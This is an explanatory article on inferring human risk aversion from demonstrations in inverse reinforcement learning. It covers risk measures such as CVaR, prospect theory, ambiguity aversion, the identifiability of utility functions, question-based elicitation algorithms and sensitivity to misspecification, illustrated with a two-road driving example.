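# Inferring human risk aversion from demonstrations

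## Risk aversion and how it is measured

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The algorithm is called the learner, and the person, or a simulated agent standing in for one, is called the demonstrator. A demonstration, such as the log of a car journey, records the situations the demonstrator met and the action taken in each. People often accept a worse average result to avoid a bad extreme. For example, a household that insures its home usually pays more in premiums than it can expect to get back. Most learners ignore this and assume that people care only about average results. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover both the demonstrator's goals and their risk attitude, which is how the demonstrator ranks uncertain outcomes beyond comparing their averages.

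### How a learner infers goals

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the demonstrator is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Each step also has either a reward, where more is better, or a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Both conventions are common, and the worked examples below use costs. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

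Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given the rewards. In the textbook formulation of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the learner receives a set of expert trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and looks for the parameters of a reward function that best explain them. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and finding the policy that does best under it. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

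The main attraction of inferring a goal from demonstrations is that the goal can carry over to situations the demonstrations never covered. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach, a model of travellers' route preferences that Google Maps fitted to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the model improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

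Some methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator chooses perfectly, while others assume nearly perfect or noisy choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that all these methods model a risk-neutral person, who tries to maximise the expected total reward and is indifferent to how widely the total might vary around it. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, make the same criticism in terms of costs rather than rewards, and add that a robot that models people this way could misjudge them most badly where safety is at stake.

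### Two roads

Suppose a driver can take either of two roads every morning. Option A, the slow road, always has a cost of 4. Option B has a cost of 1 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the driver meets a blockage and the cost is 21. The average cost of B is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3. Its variance is 0.9 × (1 − 3)² + 0.1 × (21 − 3)² = 36, so its standard deviation is 6. A risk-neutral driver takes B. A driver who takes A accepts an average cost 1 unit higher to avoid the risk of a blockage.

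A standard learner has trouble explaining that choice. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) examines the popular "noisily rational" model, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(θR), where R is the action's expected reward and θ ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Road A has an expected reward of −4 and the other road −3, so the model puts the chance of taking A at 1/(1 + e^θ). This is at most one half, when θ = 0 and the driver chooses at random, so no value of θ fits a driver who takes A nine mornings in ten. Yet such choices are common, and Kwon and colleagues note that people tend to prefer $100 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average.

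A learner that does not know the costs in advance can explain the driver's choices another way. It can conclude that the blockage costs more than 31, which would give A the lower expected cost, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4. This fits every choice the driver has made but leads to wrong predictions in other situations. For example, the learner would now expect the driver to accept a certain cost of 30 to avoid a certain blockage, which actually costs only 21. Lazzati and Metelli want to represent the task and the risk attitude as separate objects for this sort of reason. A reward function that includes the driver's caution is a poor guide to what the driver will do when the risks change.

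### Turning an uncertain cost into one number

A risk measure is a function, usually written ρ, that takes an uncertain cost Z and returns a single number. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) illustrate this with an imagined agency that requires a robot's owner to put down a deposit against the robot's possible costs before the robot can operate. The size of the deposit, ρ(Z), is the risk. A relaxed agency asks for the average cost, while a very cautious one asks for the worst possible cost, which would keep most self-driving cars off the road. The interesting measures lie between the average and the worst case.

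The simplest of them scores an option by its mean cost plus β times the variance, where a larger β means more risk aversion. A has no variance and scores 4. B scores 3 + 36β. The rule is easy to compute and popular in robotics, but it can prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse, because variance penalizes unusually low costs as well as high ones. At β = 1, B scores 39 and a third road with a certain cost of 21 scores 21, so the rule prefers the third road, although B never costs more than 21 and costs 1 nine times in ten. Majumdar and Pavone give a less extreme case, with one robot controller whose four equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, yet the rule prefers the second, which scores 3.44 against 3.75 for the first.

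Economists more often use a utility function, a curve that converts total reward into value to the person, who then maximises average value. In the version that Lazzati and Metelli use, the curve always rises, and its curvature expresses the person's risk attitude. A straight line means risk neutrality, a concave curve, which flattens as rewards grow, means risk aversion, and a convex curve means risk seeking. For costs, a risk-averse person instead has a convex disutility curve, which gets steeper as costs grow, so the twenty-first unit of cost hurts more than the first. If disutility is squared cost, A has a disutility of 16 and B has an average disutility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 441 = 45, so the driver takes A. The driver would find a certain cost of about 6.7, the square root of 45, as bad as B.

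Expected utility has long been used both as a theory of rational choice and as a description of how people choose. Singh and colleagues doubt that it describes people well. They cite a 2000 theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that if even slight aversion to moderate risks comes from the curvature of a utility function, it implies an absurd degree of aversion to large ones. This gives reason to worry about inferring people's attitudes to disasters from their everyday choices, because the inference extrapolates the utility curve from small stakes to large ones.

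A quantile criterion judges a choice by the cost it will not exceed, except with some small probability, rather than by its average cost. The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest z such that the probability of a cost greater than z is at most α. For B it is 1 at any α of 0.1 or above, and 21 at any smaller α. So a driver who plans for "all but the worst tenth of mornings" chooses B, and would still choose it if the cost of a blockage were 21 million, because the criterion depends on how often the cost exceeds the threshold and not on how far.

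Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, looks at what lies beyond. CVaR at level α is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and a smaller α means more aversion. Singh and colleagues define it as the average of all costs at or above the quantile, a formula they restrict to continuous distributions. B has only two possible costs and needs the more general definition in Majumdar and Pavone, which averages the quantiles themselves:

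CVaR(Z; α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(Z; u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

For B, the quantile is 21 for u below 0.1 and 1 for u of 0.1 or more. When α is at least 0.1, B therefore scores (0.1 × 21 + (α − 0.1) × 1)/α = 1 + 2/α. This is 3 at α = 1, 5 at α = 0.5 and 21 at α = 0.1, and the score remains 21 for every smaller α. A scores 4 at every α.

### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a family that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, picked out for finance. They proposed four properties that any sensible measure should have and called the measures that have them coherent. For uncertain costs Z and Z′:

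- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). An option that never costs more than another is not the riskier of the two.
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed c. A toll of 2 on a road raises its risk by exactly 2.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for any λ ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the risk by a hundred and changes no decision.
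- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two risks held together are no worse than the same two held apart, since one may turn out well when the other turns out badly.

Value-at-risk does not satisfy the last of these. For example, take two independent copies of B at α = 0.1. Each copy has a value-at-risk of 1, but their total cost exceeds 2 with probability 0.19, and the value-at-risk of the pair is 22. CVaR at the same level is 21 for each copy and 24 for the pair, which is below the sum of 42. Majumdar and Pavone mention that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

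| Rule the driver follows | Takes A when | Coherence axioms the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | never | none |
| Mean plus β × variance | β is above 1/36 | monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Mean of cost to the power p | p is above about 1.29 | translation invariance |
| Value-at-risk at level α | α is below 0.1 | subadditivity |
| CVaR at level α | α is below 2/3 | none |
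| Worst case | always | none |

For the power rule, the last column gives the certain cost that the driver finds as bad as the gamble. The table differs from Majumdar and Pavone on mean-variance, which they say fails translation invariance. Mean-variance satisfies that axiom because adding a constant to every cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

Majumdar and Pavone defend the axioms for robots but are less sure about subadditivity in low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, and it cannot perform the two tasks separately, so diversifying between them means little. Risk assessments can also be inconsistent over time in a Markov decision process, where costs accrue at each step. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case in which CVaR of the total cost, at α = 2/3, makes a plan unacceptable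 at the start, although the same plan is acceptable from every state the robot could reach one step later. Applying a risk measure step by step, each time to the next cost plus the risk still to come, removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is much harder to interpret.

### Gains, losses and distorted probabilities

An axiom that suits a bank or a robot may not describe how people choose. Cumulative prospect theory is based on people's choices in experiments. In the version presented in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), a person first settles on a reference point and sees each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to it. A value function then converts a gain of x into a subjective value of x^0.88, and a loss of x into −2.25 × x^0.88. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, and the exponent, being below 1, makes each further unit of gain or loss matter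 a little less.

The person also distorts probabilities. If the worst loss has probability p, its weight is w(p) = p^δ/(p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69, and a milder loss gets the remaining weight. Gains use the same formula with δ = 0.61, but the best gain is weighted first. This inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. These figures are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions.

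In the two-road example, if the driver's reference point is paying nothing, every outcome is a loss. The blockage, with probability 0.1, gets a weight of 0.17. A is worth −7.62 and B −7.45, so the driver narrowly prefers B. This driver still dislikes risk, and would accept a certain cost of up to about 3.9 to avoid a gamble that costs 3 on average, but A's cost of 4 is slightly too high. If the driver has instead come to regard 4 as the normal price of the journey, A is worth 0, while B offers a gain of 3 or a loss of 17 and is worth −2.76. The driver then takes A, although the roads are the same. Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory predicts which reference point a person will adopt, and a learner that observes only the choices has to guess it.

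The experiment also found that people avoided risk when a gain was likely or a loss unlikely, and sought it when a gain was unlikely or a loss likely. No single degree of caution can describe this pattern, which held in full for 22 of the 25 participants. The median participant found a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, more than three times the average loss of $4. But a 95 per cent chance of losing $100 was only as bad as a certain loss of $84, less than the average loss of $95. The CVaR of a loss is never below its mean, so CVaR can represent the first of these answers but not the second. Participants' caution in one kind of gamble also only weakly predicted their caution in another, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. This is a problem for any learning method that summarises a person's attitude to risk in one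 parameter.

### Known and unknown probabilities

So far we have assumed the driver knows that the blockage occurs one day in ten, but real drivers seldom know such probabilities. Decision theorists call it risk when a person knows the probabilities and ambiguity when the person does not. A thought experiment in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) shows that people treat the two differently.

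Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the second holds an unknown mix. A person chooses which urn to draw from and wins $100 if the ball is a named colour. Most people prefer the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. If they held definite beliefs about the second urn, these choices would mean that they think red has a chance below one half there and that black does too. The two chances must add up to one, so no such beliefs fit. A curved utility function can't explain the choices either, because the prizes are the same in every bet. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally and cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman for support. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman listed the preference for known odds among the findings that several experiments had confirmed.

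This preference is called ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's account, people in such situations act as if the bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimate, though they do not expect the worst. A driver who thinks the chance of a blockage is about 0.1, but plans for 0.2 because it might be that high, puts the cost of B at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 and takes A. CVaR gives B the same score at α = 0.5, because every coherent risk measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions, known as its risk envelope. Singh and colleagues regard this as a strength, since one model then covers both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. But an observer may therefore be unable to tell a driver who dislikes a known risk from one who distrusts the stated odds.

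### Outcomes nobody demonstrates

Two drivers who both take A every morning may still differ enormously in how they weigh a rare, very large cost that neither has experienced. Suppose the first minimises CVaR at α = 0.5 and the second minimises average squared cost. The first finds B as bad as a certain cost of 5 and the second finds it as bad as 6.7, so their choices on ordinary mornings do little to distinguish them. If B also carried a one-in-ten-million chance of a cost of 1,000,000, its average cost would rise only from 3 to 3.1. The first driver would then find B as bad as a certain cost of 5.2, and the second would find it as bad as 316.

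A learner could observe both drivers for a lifetime without once seeing that outcome. It also cannot safely fill the gap with experimental findings about people in general. Tversky and Kahneman found their weighting formula reasonable for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. Even if a learner can infer a risk attitude from behaviour, it is harder to establish whether that attitude extends to outcomes that nobody demonstrates.

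## Theory: what choices reveal about a utility function, and what they leave open

At least three kinds of driver would take road A, which always costs 4, over road B, which costs 1 nine times in ten and 21 when it is blocked. A cautious driver gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and one who minimises CVaR takes A when α is below 2/3. A blockage-hater minimises average cost but suffers more from a blockage than the learner assumes, and takes A if a blockage privately costs them more than 31. A pessimist also minimises average cost and agrees that a blockage costs 21, but overestimates how often blockages happen. If the pessimist believes the probability of a blockage is q, they expect B to cost 1 + 20q, which is more than 4 when q is above 0.15.

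Suppose the cautious driver uses α = 0.5, the driver who hates blockages has a private cost of 41, and the pessimist believes q is 0.2. All three then find B exactly as bad as a certain cost of 5. A learner therefore cannot tell them apart by varying the cost of A, but can do so by asking two other questions.

| Driver | A or B on an ordinary morning | A certain cost of 30 or a certain blockage | A or B after hearing that the chance of a blockage is 0.1 |
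|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (CVaR at α = 0.5) | A | blockage | A |
| Blockage-hater (private cost 41) | A | cost of 30 | A |
| Pessimist (believes 0.2) | A | blockage | B |

When a driver chooses between outcomes that are certain, neither beliefs nor risk attitude can affect the choice, so it helps to show how bad the driver considers a blockage. Telling the driver the probability of a blockage establishes what they believe, as long as they accept the figure.

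Logs of everyday behaviour seldom contain such questions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the general point that choices reveal payoffs only under assumptions about how the environment works, which options were open and what the person knew. If the learner's model omits one of these, the learned reward can include its effect. Two methods can then predict the same behaviour even though their learned rewards mean different things.

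### A penalty that works in only one place

A risk-neutral learner that sees only ordinary mornings will treat every driver as having a particular dislike of blockages, adding a penalty to the cost of a blockage until A looks better on average. For the cautious driver above, a penalty of 20 makes the learner's penalised average for B equal to the driver's CVaR, which is 1 + 40p when the chance of a blockage, p, is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the learner's average keeps rising, but the driver's CVaR stays at 21 because the worst half of mornings already consists entirely of blockages. At p = 0.6, the learner assigns B a cost of 25 and predicts that the driver would accept a certain cost of 23 to avoid it, when the driver would actually prefer B.

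Other kinds of caution are harder to match with a penalty. A driver who minimises average squared cost finds B as bad as a certain cost of 6.7 when p is 0.1, and the learner can match this by setting the cost of a blockage to 58. With that setting unchanged, if p falls to 0.01, the driver would accept a certain cost of up to 2.3 to avoid B, but the learner predicts only 1.6. If p rises to 0.5, the driver would accept up to 14.9, but the learner predicts 29.5. The penalty therefore understates the driver's caution about rare blockages and overstates it about common ones.

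Choosing a different reward function does not remove this problem in general. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied Markovian reward functions, which depend only on the current state and action. They asked whether, given one reward function whose discounted total over a trajectory is G, another could have a total equal to f(G), where f is a curve that expresses risk aversion. They proved that if two reward functions rank all possible trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor per step is at least 0.5, one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. So f must be a straight line, which rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic curves that economists normally use for risk aversion.

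The intuition is that rewards add up over time. To make the tenth unit worth less than the first, a reward function would have to depend on how many units the person already has, and a Markovian reward can do that only if the state records this number. The theorem assumes that any sequence of states and actions could occur. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state records the past, and a reward placed at the end of each path can match any utility curve. The two-road example is such a tree, which is why a penalty fits it. But Skalse and Abate point out that building this reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

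Their result also depends on a strict definition of expressing an attitude. The reward must rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, because in complex environments an algorithm rarely finds the best policy and has to choose well among the others. If the reward only has to make one given policy optimal, a suitable Markovian reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A risk-neutral learner can therefore explain much cautious behaviour after the fact, so a good fit in one environment is weak evidence that it has found the person's goals.

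### A utility curve over the total

In the model of Lazzati and Metelli, the demonstrator has a reward function r for the task and a separate utility function U for the attitude to risk, and chooses the policy π that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. U is continuous and always rises, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix the scale.

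Because U applies to the total, the best action can depend on what the demonstrator has already collected. In one of their examples, a person must choose between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Someone who arrives with €1,000 may well gamble, and someone who arrives with nothing may prefer the sure €50, although both face the same options in the same state. Most of the 15 people who answered their questionnaire behaved this way. Earlier models for risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes cannot represent this behavior because they assumed Markovian policies, which depend only on the current state.

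Ignoring the running total can be expensive. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task in which the demonstrator has a total of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and must then choose between a sure 0.5 and a 65 per cent chance of 1. Under the utility curve they chose, always taking the sure reward and always gambling have the same expected utility, 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. A demonstrator who gambles only after already collecting 1 gets about 3.0. (They give the gain as 0.5, but the numbers in their proof yield 0.4.)

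An algorithm can find the best policy under this model by adding the running total of reward to the state. It gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is U of the total. This makes the problem risk-neutral, so standard planning methods can solve it. It also avoids the limitation in the theorem about Markovian rewards, since the state now contains the information needed to compute a curved utility. The method is much harder to apply when the reward is unknown, because the learner can't compute a running total and would have to store the whole history of states and actions instead.

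If the environment is deterministic, meaning every action has a known result, U has no influence on behaviour (their Proposition 3.2). Each policy then leads to one total, and because U always rises, the highest total has the highest utility whatever the curvature. A learner therefore cannot infer risk attitude from the certain choices that exposed the blockage-hater, and needs risky choices as well. For example, recordings of a worker on a perfectly predictable assembly line contain no information about how cautious the worker is.

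### The feasible set

In principle a learner could try to infer U when it knows r, infer r when it knows U, or infer both. Lazzati and Metelli study the case in which r is known, which they call utility learning, and describe it as a step toward the harder problem of inferring both. Even then, behaviour rarely leads to a single answer. They define the feasible set as all the utility functions under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal:

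{U : J(π_E; U) = max over π of J(π; U)},

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and J is expected utility. Equivalently, U is feasible if it makes each of the demonstrator's actions optimal in every situation the demonstrator actually reaches, where a situation includes the running total.

The two-road example shows how little one choice can reveal. Let D be the driver's disutility of cost, scaled so that D(1) = 0 and D(21) = 1. Taking A means that D(4) is at most 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A risk-neutral driver's D would be a straight line, with D(4) = 0.15, so the learner can rule out risk neutrality. But the feasible set still contains every rising curve with D(4) at or below 0.1, including squared cost, with D(4) = 0.034, and a much gentler curve with D(4) = 0.09.

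Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can make a learned utility fail at each task one might want it for. The most obvious task is predicting what the demonstrator will do in a new environment. Two feasible utilities can imply entirely different optimal policies once the transition probabilities change (Proposition 4.1). In the driver's case, if the chance of a blockage falls to 0.05, the squared-cost driver still takes A, but a driver with the gentler curve takes B. Changing only the rewards can have the same effect (Proposition 4.2). If the cost of A changed to 8, the prediction would depend on D(8), which the driver's earlier choices barely constrain.

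Imitation can fail even in the original environment (Proposition 4.3). In the proof, the demonstrator chooses a sure return of 0.5 over a 9 per cent chance of 1 and over a sure return of 0. One feasible utility gives both the sure 0.5 and the gamble a value of 0.1, so a learner that optimises it may take the gamble. Under another feasible utility, the sure 0.5 is worth 1.099 and the gamble 0.099. If that is the demonstrator's true utility, a learner that takes the gamble loses nine tenths of the value, even though its choice is optimal under the first utility. Someone who wants only imitation could copy the actions directly, or match how often the demonstrator obtains each total return, as *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) does.

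A learner might also want to judge how good another policy is by the demonstrator's standards. Lazzati and Metelli show that two feasible utilities can disagree about this by 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 (Proposition 4.4). In their example, which has no randomness, the demonstrator can get a total of 0, 1 or 2 and chooses 2. That choice leaves open whether a total of 1 is worth 0.1 or 1.1.

These are existence proofs, so they do not establish how often such failures happen. Some of the constructions are also odd. In the proof of Proposition 4.1, the demonstrator prefers the more spread-out of two gambles with the same average return, which is risk-seeking. If the learner had ruled out risk-seeking from the start, the only curve left would be a straight line over those returns, and the example would fail. Ruling out risk-seeking does not help with the driver, though, because both curves above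 represent risk-averse people and still disagree.

### What many environments can add

A learner can shrink the feasible set by watching the same person in several environments and keeping only the utilities that fit their behavior in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can in principle identify U completely (Proposition 4.5), and their proof gives a procedure.

The procedure uses a standard gamble, a question that economists have long used to measure utility. The learner offers a choice between a sure return g and a gamble that pays H with probability q and 1 otherwise, and varies q until the demonstrator is indifferent. Then U(g) = q × H + (1 − q) × U(1). Given U(1), this equation gives the utility of any return between 1 and H, and a similar gamble between 0 and 1 gives the lower part of the curve. To find U(1), the learner needs three indifference points that link U(0.5),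 U(1) and U(1.5), because no gamble in this setting has 0 and H as its two outcomes. If H = 2 and the demonstrator is indifferent at q = 0.5 in all three, then U(1) = 1, the same as for a risk-neutral person, whose utility function is a straight line.

The result requires very strong assumptions. The learner must see the demonstrator in every possible environment with the given number of states, actions and steps. In each environment, it must see all of the optimal policies so that it can detect indifference. The demonstrator must never make a mistake and must have the same U everywhere. Even then, the result covers only returns between 0 and H.

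An approximation needs much less data. Each answer to a standard gamble shows whether the indifference point is above or below the q offered. If the learner chooses each q to halve the remaining range, ten error-free answers locate the point to within a thousandth. But someone has to ask the questions. A learner that only observes a person's ordinary life may never see a close choice between the relevant outcomes, however long it watches.

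Results about learning rewards from risk-neutral demonstrators are more encouraging. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, mention an earlier theorem by Cao and others that two environments are enough if the transition probabilities are suitable and the demonstrator's choices are random in a certain way. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments, even if the learner has not fully identified it, when the transition probabilities in the original environments differ in the right way. Lazzati and Metelli do not give a comparably small number of environments for learning utilities.

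### Two algorithms for utility learning

With finite data, the learner can't tell exactly which utilities are feasible. Lazzati and Metelli therefore measure how far a utility is from fitting a demonstrator in one environment. This incompatibility is the highest expected utility achievable there minus the expected utility the demonstrator achieves, so it is zero for a feasible utility. The learner adds up the incompatibilities over N environments and accepts utilities whose sum is at most a tolerance Δ.

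Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, checks a utility that someone proposes. It works as follows:

1. For each environment, draw samples from a simulator to estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Round rewards and totals to a grid, so that the number of possible running totals stays manageable.
3. Compute the total reward in each of the demonstrator's trajectories, and average the proposed utility over these totals.
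4. Find the best achievable expected utility by planning with the running total as part of the state.
5. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 4, add up the differences over all environments, and accept the utility if the sum is at most Δ.

Given enough data, CATY-UL is right with high probability about every utility whose true incompatibility is below Δ − ε or above Δ + ε, but it has no guarantee for those in between. To check a single utility, the number of demonstrations needed per environment grows as N²H²/ε², ignoring logarithms. To check many utilities at once, it grows as N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴, where L limits how steep the utility curves can be. With one environment (N = 1), five steps (H = 5), ε = 0.1 and L = 2, the first expression is 2,500 and the second is 25 million. These are only the leading terms of a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm may need far less data in practice.

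TRACTOR-UL instead searches for a utility that fits the demonstrations. It starts from an initial curve and works out how a person with that utility would behave in each environment. It then simulates this behaviour and compares the resulting totals with the demonstrator's. The algorithm lowers the utility of totals that the simulated person reaches more often than the demonstrator does, and raises the utility of those reached less often. Next it replaces the curve with the closest one that never falls, is not too steep and has the right endpoints. After many rounds it returns the average of all the curves.

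For example, suppose the algorithm starts with a risk-neutral driver, for whom D(4) = 0.15. That driver takes B, whereas the demonstrator always takes A and has a cost of 4. The algorithm therefore makes a cost of 4 less bad each round, until D(4) falls below 0.1 and the simulated driver also takes A. The curve then stops changing because the two drivers match. If the steps are small, D(4) ends up near the least cautious value that explains the choice, although the demonstrator may be far more cautious.

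The guarantee for TRACTOR-UL has the same limitation. After on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ rounds, the curve has an incompatibility of at most ε with high probability. It therefore explains the observed behaviour almost perfectly but need not be close to the demonstrator's own utility. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the reward and can find the closest permitted curve exactly, and that the demonstrator acts optimally everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the last assumption, but for sets of feasible rewards rather than utilities.

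### Choosing the questions

If a few well-chosen environments reveal more than a long record of similar ones, the learner should choose the environments itself. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) develops this idea for automated investment advisers, which have to find out how much risk a client will accept. The learner doesn't know the client's cost function or risk measure, which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. It has a finite list of candidate pairs of cost function and risk measure, and assumes that one pair is correct.

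In each round the learner sets the probabilities of the outcomes that follow each action, and the client picks the best action. The learner then computes each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the client's action is than the best one if that candidate is correct. A candidate with a large regret loses most of its weight but not all of it, so one mistaken answer need not eliminate the correct candidate.

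Cheng and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, any two different candidates would act differently in at least one environment. For example, no question that sets a fixed cost against a stated blockage probability of 50 per cent or less can separate the cautious driver from the blockage-hater, but a choice between a certain cost of 23 and a 60 per cent chance of a blockage does. Their result implies that even random questions eventually concentrate the weight on the right candidate. In simulations, questions that the algorithm designed concentrated it much faster.

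They also study long sequences of decisions, where the client's discount factor is unknown too. In this setting, the client applies the risk measure at each step to the value of the next state, instead of once to the total. This model of a person differs from Lazzati and Metelli's, and the best policy no longer depends on the running total.

The finite list is a serious limitation, and simulations in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give some idea of how much it matters. In one test, a simulated person picked the better option only 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm had provisionally identified the right preference after about 100 rounds of questioning. In another, the true preference, which combined CVaR at levels 0.2 and 0.1 with value-at-risk at level 0.2, was missing from the list. The algorithm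 settled on a candidate with the same weights but with 0.3 in place of 0.2, and its confidence in that candidate went to 1.

That is a reasonable approximation for many purposes. But the final probability only compares candidates with each other, so it doesn't show when the answer is wrong. A learner may be certain of its answer only because it considered few candidates.

### Risk and time together

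Someone who saves most of their income may be afraid of being poor in old age, or may just be patient. Cheng and colleagues represent patience with one discount factor. Cao and colleagues let the discount factor vary over time, so that a client can give extra weight to certain years, such as those when a child goes to college.

In their model, the client divides wealth between a safe bond and a risky stock, and decides how much to spend. The client tries to maximise

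E[∫ β(t) U₁(c(t)) dt + β(T) U₂(X(T))],

where c(t) is spending at time t, X(T) is wealth at the end, and β(t) is the weight on time t. The curve U₁ represents the client's attitude to spending and U₂ the attitude to final wealth. Unlike Lazzati and Metelli, who apply one utility to the total reward, they apply U₁ to spending at each moment. The client's actions can still depend on past luck, because current wealth is part of the state.

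Cao and colleagues give sufficient conditions under which the client's full optimal plan identifies both utility functions and the weights on time. Randomness again matters, since they recall an earlier finding that if investments have predictable returns, infinitely many utility functions lead to the same pattern of spending. Risk and time also affect different parts of the plan, which helps the learner separate them. In the best-known special case, with one kind of power utility, the share of wealth in stocks depends on the curvature of the utility but not on the discount rate, whereas spending depends on both. The learner can therefore infer risk attitude from the portfolio and then patience from the spending.

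For actual data, they use a simpler model with a constant discount rate and some randomness in the client's choices, and look for the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. They prove that the likelihood has a simple hill shape near the true parameters, so a search that starts close enough will find them. The proof does not cover searches that start far away. Their two numerical tests used simulated investment problems.

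### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every method so far assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator's goals lead to behaviour. In two further papers, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked how much goes wrong if that assumption is slightly false. They considered the three models of the demonstrator that most algorithms use: one who is perfectly optimal, one who is noisily rational, and one who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

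Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error. The noisily rational model still leads to a reward with the correct best policies as long as the demonstrator sometimes tries every action and takes the best action most often. A risk-averse driver who takes A most mornings, although B is better on average, does not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not apply to the people that risk-sensitive methods are for.

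None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, however small the error in either, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and Skalse and Abate consider 0.5 very large. In 2023, they had presumed that a small error in either would lead to a reward with similar best policies.

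For example, suppose the learner thinks a road has a 0.1 chance of being blocked. If the road costs 1 when clear and 21 when blocked, its average cost is 3, so a risk-neutral learner treats it as equivalent to a road that always costs 3. The same is true of a road that costs −99 when clear and 921 when blocked. If the true chance of a blockage is 0.11, the first pair of costs averages 3.2 and the second averages 13.2. More extreme pairs would make the gap arbitrarily large, and no demonstration at the learner's assumed odds could rule them out.

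Assuming the wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, without changing behaviour. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, for a noisily optimal demonstrator, behaviour alone can never distinguish rewards that differ only by such additions. But if the correct factor is γ′ instead of γ, each step leaves a remainder proportional to (γ − γ′) × Φ, which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can. This is a strong reason to infer time preference together with risk attitude, as Cao and colleagues do, instead of assuming a discount rate.

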